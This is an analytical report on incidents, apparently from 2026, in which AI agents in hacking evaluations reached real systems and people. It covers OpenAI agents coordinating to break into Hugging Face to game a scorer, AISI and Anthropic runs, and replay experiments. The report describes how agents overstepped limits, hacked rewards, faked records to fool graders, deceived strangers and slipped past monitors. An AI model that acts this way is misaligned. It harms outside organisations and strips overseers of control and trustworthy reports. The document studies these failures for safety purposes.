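The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent gets one program and one flaw, and proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block such work in its public products. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a service on OpenAI's internal network that many sandboxes shared.

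Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs the specified flaw does not allow an attack. The agents improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on it were among the unsolved 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

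About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products offer, and many ran for days. Agents that could do more reasoning were more likely to end up on the message board.

### From a request for help to a break-in

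On July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a short request for help where agents in other sandboxes could find it. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but within a few hours more than 50 were exchanging messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others adopted rules for pausing or vetoing risky steps. Some ruined their own chances of passing the test to collect information for the rest. METR believes the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run.

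On July 10, an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next morning it obtained internal files from one of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. In a July update to its first statement on the case, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used four accounts on four other services.

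The damage could have been worse. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent only simulated destructive commands to cloud services and "wasn't trying to break things".

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face ended the attack on July 13 by shutting out the remaining agents, before OpenAI knew the attack was happening.

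### Why the agents attacked

In its first statement, OpenAI said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. METR found that most of the models already had a way to get the answers. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report, agents had found a cheat within four hours that produced the flag for any task.

But the agents had also read the research paper behind the test. They inferred from it that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' runs.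 When it had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

The inference about the scorer was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores. The break-in still fits the definition of goal-driven harm, because the agents chose it as a means of passing the test.

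This was reward hacking on a very large scale, and OpenAI's training had probably encouraged it. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library that it was not allowed to see. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. Some exercises were broken in ways OpenAI had not noticed, and when an exercise has no legitimate solution, only agents that break the rules can earn the reward.

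### What the agents knew

The transcripts that METR read in August contradict the suggestion in Forlini's July article that the models might not have considered their behaviour cheating. Each agent's instructions allowed it to use only the specified flaw. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. METR searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for such statements and found them often. It found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

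An agent's written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to its motives, but some of the agents' actions support the same conclusion. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as temporary diagnostics. It would have had little reason to mislabel the change if it had thought the change was permitted.

A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person into granting access. A third decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers but kept using the stolen credentials. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do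 it.

### How common the behaviour was

The case rules out a strict version of the no-tendency explanation, but it doesn't give a single rate at which agents attempt harm. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, at most 6% used the message board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

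An agent's behaviour therefore depended heavily on whether it had found the others. A test of isolated agents could badly underestimate the attempt rate *a* for agents that can communicate. The 700 attackers also do not count as independent cases, because they copied one another's methods and adopted one another's goals.

The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. The earliest attempt in OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack came on May 8, during training, from an agent doing an office-style task that nobody had asked to hack anything. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on linked files it could not open. After a long search for a solution, it tried to break through the software-installation service to reach the internet, but failed. The situation closely resembles the sales report example.

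### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about the test | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
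| July 5 | Another alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | OpenAI shut down the compromised service, revoked the agents' credentials and paused some tests |
| July 7 | OpenAI had rebuilt the service | It restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | It did not intervene |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
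| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the test within six hours |
| July 20 | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

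OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on July 21. It later paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in. The people who responded to it identified the message board and the test the agents were taking. Yet OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board on July 5 and 6, when they were deciding whether to restart.

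An alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, so the chance *s* that oversight stops an attempt is the chance of detecting it multiplied by the chance that people then respond in time. If a monitor detects 90% of attempts but people act on only a tenth of its alerts, oversight stops 9%. In June, OpenAI failed mostly at responding. From July 8 to July 13 it also failed at detection, since no alert about the attack reached its staff.

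The repair on July 5 and 6 also fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI closed the routes the agents had used but restarted the test with the same impossible tasks and persistent models. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on July 19, in what OpenAI describes as a separate chain of events from the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week late. It might have taken longer without the second attack, although Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence and could have made the connection itself.

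Hugging Face's detection worked better. Its system uses language models to pick out serious signals from routine security data, and it flagged the intrusion while the agents were still active. This gives some support to the prevention explanation, but the control belonged to the victim, and a smaller organisation might not have had one.

### Ability without supervision

Neither part of the limited-autonomy explanation still applied to this kind of harm. The agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about and combined them to attack a professionally run company. They also worked for days without a person approving their actions or reading their messages.

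Their success also shows that a group's chance of success *c* can be much higher than its members' time horizons suggest, because a time horizon measures what one agent can do alone. The group on the message board could continue a project after an agent's run ended, and when one action succeeded among thousands that failed, the result was soon available to every agent.

Ability, supervision and safeguards all differed from normal use in this incident, so it alone cannot show which difference mattered most. The harm appeared when the agents were neither weak nor supervised, which fits the view that weakness or supervision had kept harm rare. But OpenAI had also removed its production safeguards, and the prevention explanation predicts more harm in that case too. To separate these effects, someone would have to change one factor and hold the others fixed.

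### The hundredfold reduction

OpenAI tried something close to this after the incident. It built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym. OpenAI compared models running with the short, generic instructions it uses to test research models against models running with the software and standing instructions of a public product. In preliminary experiments, the product setup could reduce the tendency to less than 1% of its original level.

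The task stayed the same, so the result suggests that the production set-up makes a large difference by itself. This could explain why customers had seen few break-ins even though the models were capable of them. The result supports prevention in a broad sense, because the protection came from what the company had put around the model.

But it does not show that controls were blocking attempts. The production instructions encourage an agent to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, so they probably work by making it attempt such actions less often, which lowers *a* and leaves *s* unchanged. The no-tendency explanation also predicts few attempts. The experiment suggests that a low attempt rate may depend on the instructions a model receives. Companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's models usually write their own instructions, so they may not get the same protection.

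OpenAI does not give the baseline rate, the number of runs or the models it tested. It credits the set-up of ChatGPT in one passage of its report and that of Codex in another. It writes that the tendency "can" drop this far, which could describe the best of several results. The number of runs matters because rare events take a lot of testing to measure. If half of the baseline runs compromised outside systems, a hundredfold drop would mean a rate below 0.5%, and by the rule of three it would take about 600 clean runs to establish that. With a baseline of 5%, it would take about 6,000.

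### Replaying the attack with an automated reviewer

OpenAI also ran Codex's automated reviewer over records from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. This is more direct evidence for the prevention explanation, because the agents had certainly attempted these actions and the test checked whether a control would have caught them.

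A replay cannot show how the agents would have responded to being flagged. If a flag ended the run, catching most dangerous actions would probably have stopped each agent early. If a flag only blocked the action, these unusually persistent agents would have tried something else. If 700 agents had each made one attempt and the reviewer had missed 5% of those attempts, 35 would have got through, and any agent that succeeded could have told the rest how.

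Some of the actions might never have reached the reviewer in normal use. In Codex, it examines only actions that need extra permission, and the agents got out through a service they already had permission to use. OpenAI also does not report how often the reviewer would have flagged harmless work in the same test, so it is unclear whether the test could have run with the reviewer on.

OpenAI similarly claims that the monitor that now reads its agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had studied the incident and improved its monitoring techniques to recognise this type of behaviour, so detecting the same incident is a weak test. People would also have had to act on the alert, and in June people had let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within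 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in these findings, since they imply that its customers are safer than its test environment was. No outsider has checked them, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. METR thought the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but it did not test this. OpenAI also reports that its classifiers would have flagged ExploitGym work as unsafe. They might have been less useful in the May training run, which began with a request to complete a spreadsheet.

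### What six days could establish

METR's investigation is the main independent check on OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that, while drafting the report, it considered whether treating OpenAI harshly would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

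At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. After they pointed this out, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. To check that set, METR picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them. The figures for the size of the message board are therefore fairly reliable.

The findings about motives are less certain. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. These analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR noticed no case of an analysis agent lying but could not rule it out. An early search for deception also missed that the attacking agents had tampered with their own records, which METR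 discovered only on its third visit.

The two reports seem to conflict about that tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Yet at least 96 of the transcripts METR received contain the faked commands that Cotra described, which the agents meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one METR received. If they use the same one, the faked commands could have misled a monitor that reads only actions.

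OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini's August article points out. Based on METR's description, the instructions are very unlikely to have authorised the attack. The exact wording could still show how strongly OpenAI urged the agents to keep going, and whether it told them what to do when a task proved impossible.

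## Other test runs that reached real people and systems

Anthropic began searching its test records on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On July 28, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its tests had been targeting real people. Anthropic and AISI both published the number of runs they examined, so readers can calculate how often their agents reached real people or systems.

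### The UK institute's ten runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a capture-the-flag exercise, in which agents attack simulated computer networks to retrieve a hidden flag. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as OpenAI had for ExploitGym. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet.

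| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and as high as 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

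Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the agent found an open-source software project online and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It submitted harmful code to the project, invented a second person to endorse the code, and wrote to the maintainers under false names. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It then planned to wait a few minutes before posting praise from the invented reviewer, so the praise would look independent.

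AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the exercise to succeed. But agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs where the instructions were correct. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The prompt did not explain how agents could use the internet.

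### Anthropic's six runs, and a seventh

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

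Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs, all against a company with the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic's fuller analysis, published in September, describes one of these runs in detail. The agent took about 1,800 actions against the simulated target without finding the flag, then came across the real company. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

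In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet it could see was simulated. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One company's system leaked its login credentials, which the agent used to enter that company's database.

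In the sixth run, an unreleased research model's simulated target shut down partway through the test. The model looked for a replacement, tested whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet. It broke into an unrelated organisation's systems and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

In August Anthropic found a seventh run, from January, in records that its first scan had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the test, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and meanwhile broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

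### Why the two rates cannot be compared

AISI counted ten runs in 122, or 8.2%. Anthropic counted six in 141,006, or 0.0043% (about one in 23,500). AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two organisations counted different things.

AISI counted every out-of-scope action it found on the live internet, and its agents' most serious attempts failed. Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. AISI's count would be close to zero by that standard. In the nearest case, a member of the public who was suspicious of the harmful code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Anthropic did not report how many runs contained failed attempts, so its figure can't be converted to AISI's standard.

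The denominators differ just as much. AISI's 122 runs were all attempts at the same kind of challenge, whereas Anthropic pooled many tests, most of which may have given Claude little reason to look beyond its target. Anthropic did not publish how many times it ran the test with the matching company name. If it ran that test 400 times, the four break-ins would be 1% of those runs. If it ran it only 50 times, they would be 8%, about the same as AISI's rate.

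The conditions also differed in ways that could change an agent's behaviour.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Deliberate | Open by mistake |
| Instructions | Listed some systems as in or out of scope, with no rules for using the internet | Described a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look |
| Obstacles | A hard task, which some prompts wrongly made to look impossible | In at least six of the seven runs, trouble reaching the target or finding the flag |
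| Reason for the review | A security alert during this evaluation | OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face |
| Search method | Automated scans and expert reading | A search by AI agents, which missed one set of records |

AISI reported on this batch of runs because something had gone wrong in it, so 8.2% probably overstates the rate across all of AISI's hacking tests. Anthropic's scan was broader but shallower, and is more likely to have missed cases. The seventh run doesn't belong in the same count as the six because it lay outside the 141,006. Seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, is not a meaningful rate of break-ins because the wider search covered many records unrelated to hacking tests.

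In the four-factor model, AISI's figure is closer to an attempt rate for agents with a hard task, an open connection and few restraints, while Anthropic's is closer to a rate of completed harms across a large and varied testing programme. Neither figure measures how often agents do such things in ordinary work.

### What ended each case

| Case | What ended it | What the agent had done by then |
|---|---|---|
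| AISI, harmful code | A human maintainer refused the code | Deceived and pressured people for over a day |
| AISI, the whole evaluation | A network alert, after which staff ended every run within an hour | Taken 19 out-of-scope actions over about three days |
| Opus 4.7 | The company's server stopped responding | Copied user data and deleted an account |
| Mythos 5 | PyPI's own security systems removed the package within an hour, and the run later timed out | Reached 15 systems and entered one company's database |
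| Research model | The model stopped itself | Broken into one organisation |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The run used up its budget | Gained administrator access and read personal information |

Neither Anthropic's nor Irregular's controls interrupted any of the seven runs, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing. PyPI probably limited the damage by removing the package, but this did not stop the agent, which was preparing another package when its session ended. AISI says that people's caution prevented the worst outcomes in its case, sometimes narrowly.

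The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it seemed in July, when Anthropic cited it as a sign that more advanced models might respond better. When the company later replayed the run from just before that decision, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never have stopped.

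Anthropic also checked whether the protections in its public products would have intervened in the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, but they reacted to the test's instructions before the agent had done anything out of scope, so they would have prevented the test itself. Auto mode's automated check would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

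A separate monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. METR's exercise earlier in the year had suggested that monitors become much stronger when they can read an agent's reasoning. This result shows that reading the reasoning can also make monitors weaker, if that reasoning rests on a mistaken view of what the agent is doing.

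### One testing company, several disclosures

OpenAI and Meta disclosed further incidents within a week of Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI said on August 4 that its models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because the site shared the fictional target's name. On August 5, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation during a test. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, The News reported. In a letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned Meta's containment and monitoring, and asked how the company decides to reduce a model's guardrails for a test.

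These cases are not independent of Anthropic's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one underlying issue and calls them "not materially separate incidents". It says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Treating each company's announcement as new evidence would count one flawed testing set-up several times.

Irregular argues that the main incident reveals little about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could easily break into it. That is a good argument about the models' ability to attack the site, but a weaker one about their willingness to do so. Models from more than one developer attacked the same site, which makes a quirk of one company's training a less likely explanation for that willingness. Irregular also says that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority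 of runs.

The word "misconfiguration" may make the cause sound simpler than it was. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the tests had internet access to make them more realistic, and the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic also describes a misunderstanding with its partner.

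### Agents looking for public statistics

The agents in all these tests were asked to hack something, but OpenAI's spreadsheet case in May had already shown that agents can also overstep on ordinary tasks. Reports from September add more examples. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) describes a Transluce study of records from a public service that loads web pages and logs what happens. Transluce found 6,467 records with significant evidence of agent-like activity between November 2025 and September 2026, and noted that the agents' tasks "were not cyber-related".

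On June 20, an OpenAI agent was looking for a figure for government spending on skin medicines in part of Australia when the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare blocked its download. The agent kept trying, got past the site's protections, and took the file from a server not meant for the public. The file itself was public, so the harm was small, but the behaviour closely matches the sales report example. On March 6, an agent had tried one workaround after another to get data from Thailand's narcotics control office. YAC News also reports that Australia was investigating an agent that had read non-public files and written files to an internal government server.

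The accounts differ on how far such agents got. According to YAC News, none of the intrusion attempts that Transluce identified appears to have worked. Hof (2026), in *More agents go rogue*, writes that a group of agents, at least two of them OpenAI's, hacked into a government agency. The two accounts may describe different events, or only one may count getting past a download block as hacking. Both are press accounts, which are weaker evidence than the transcripts behind the AISI and Anthropic cases.

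Transluce's records do not give a rate either, because one task can produce many records. The Australian download produced more than 100. If every task produced that many, the 6,467 records would represent only about 65 tasks. The records also overrepresent persistent agents, because agents that gave up after the first refusal would leave fewer records.

In a controlled test, Anthropic gave its models simulations of ordinary programming jobs that they could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic designed the jobs to be impossible, so these percentages don't measure how often such situations arise.

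OpenAI's agents also used other people's websites to talk to one another. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had kept quiet about one such case for weeks. SiliconANGLE reported that the agents first wrote to the wiki on May 24, and that when a volunteer moderator began deleting their pages in June, backup pages appeared. It also reported that visitors from OpenAI's network came to the site on June 21 and that the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to be written up in publications. Satter and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, found that agents had used more than ten other sites in the same way, but judged that this did not amount to hacking.

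### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and later resumed them under new rules. A classifier now monitors high-risk tests as they run. If an agent aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks its testing partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution before they run it.

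Another of the new rules is that prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent that finds a working connection can treat the old wording as evidence that the connection is fake. The new wording is clear whether or not the connection is real.

Anthropic thinks that flaws in training also contributed. In April it had stopped changing its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. To study the effect of such flaws, it trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems to complete its task. Anthropic reported in September that this model attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of its production models did.

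Anthropic also admitted a mistake in training Mythos 5. It had made one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked, and another without them. Staff found the second version more usable, partly because it asked fewer unnecessary questions, and the company released it. Anthropic now believes leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the model's unusual recklessness.

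Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. AISI also intends to work with METR to review its own case.

### Whose goal the agents pursued

The July report makes a good case that Claude was doing what its testers wanted. They gave it a capture-the-flag exercise, which is an instruction to break into a system, and wrongly told it in the prompt that there was no internet. Realistic targets are normal in such tests, so an agent that believed the prompt had reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise. The agents kept looking for the flag throughout and did not copy themselves elsewhere. The September analysis adds that they neither worked with other agents nor tried to hide evidence. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure and saw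 no model pursuing a goal of its own.

By September, Anthropic had withdrawn part of that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said it believed. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the run the agent had clearly made that judgment about only 1%. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It still found no goal beyond the assigned task.

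AISI's agent is harder to describe as merely mistaken. When a stranger exposed the harmful code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. These steps make sense only as ways of changing what people believed so that they would accept the code. AISI calls this "goal-directed deception" and says it emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. If an assigned goal is enough to make an agent lie to strangers, even without an agenda of its own, then giving it a harmless goal does not make it safe.

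One could object that deceiving fictional people is legitimate in a fictional exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have concluded that the developers on it were part of the scenario. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

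Newport explains the agents' behavior mechanically and rejects the idea that they are developing minds of their own. A language model learns to produce text that could plausibly have appeared in its training data. An agent program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats, sometimes for days. A plan to steal the answers to a test is plausible as text, even though a junior engineer would know that it defeats the purpose. In Newport's view, an unpredictable source of plans with powerful tools and no supervision will sooner or later do something harmful, even without a hidden motive. Newport adds that other impressive systems, such as Tesla's driving software and the protein-folding program AlphaFold, plan in other ways and have never gone "rogue", and therefore blames the companies that left such agents running.

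This explanation is simple and fits the lack of supervision in nearly every case, but it is less convincing about training. Newport accepts that companies adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training, but thinks this is much too crude a way to teach complicated human norms. Anthropic's simulations suggest that this later training can change behaviour a good deal. In a staged capture-the-flag test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic warns that its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that the models took such actions only when they said, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake.

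None of the three says the agents had a separate agenda. The remaining dispute is whether the harm came from a false belief, a willingness to hurt others to complete the task, or plausible text that nobody was checking.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

In its replays, Anthropic restarted runs from chosen points, changed one thing the agent could see, and recorded what the agent did next.

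| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | At one key decision, it said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often (around 45%) |
| A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
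| A record showing that the target was an established business | Opus 4.7 | It went on engaging with the site about as often (67% instead of 69%) |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | It engaged with the site in 23% of replays, mostly just to read it |
| A way to abandon a broken task without penalty | Research model | It quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target |
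| A reminder of which systems were in scope | Mythos 5 | It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder had just appeared, but in 40% if it was three turns old |

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it falsely believed that its target was not real, it should have attacked less often as evidence to the contrary grew. It attacked less often only when that evidence left no room for doubt, which favours recklessness as the explanation, at least for this model. Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real, and a clear sign that it lacked permission restrained it. The two models may therefore have caused similar harm for different reasons.

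The fading reminder fits Newport's account best. An agent whose next step depends heavily on the text just before it would drift back to what it had been doing, as Mythos 5 often did, whereas one with a settled understanding of its limits should still remember them three turns later. But the same agent spent more than a thousand actions overcoming obstacles to publish its package, which looks like sustained pursuit of an aim. Newport could answer that an agent continuing a plausible story about a persistent hacker would also persist. Researchers could test this by keeping the task the same but changing the story around it, for instance by presenting it as an accountant's errand instead of a hacker's challenge. If the agent is mainly continuing a familiar kind of story, its behaviour should change with the framing, but if it is pursuing the result, it should find new ways to reach it.

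The research model's readiness to quit is evidence against a private goal, as are the early Opus 4.6's eight attempts to give up. An agent that wanted access for its own purposes would have little reason to leave once it had found some. Researchers could test this more directly by giving an agent the flag in the middle of a break-in. If it stopped, it was probably only after the flag, but if it kept collecting credentials that the task no longer required, that would be much harder to explain as pursuit of the assigned goal. Researchers could also compare what agents seek across unrelated tasks. So far this has changed with the assignment, from a flag in one case to the cost of skin medicines in another. A private goal would be more plausible if agents on many different assignments kept acquiring the same thing, such as money or lasting access to computers, even when their tasks didn't call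 for it.
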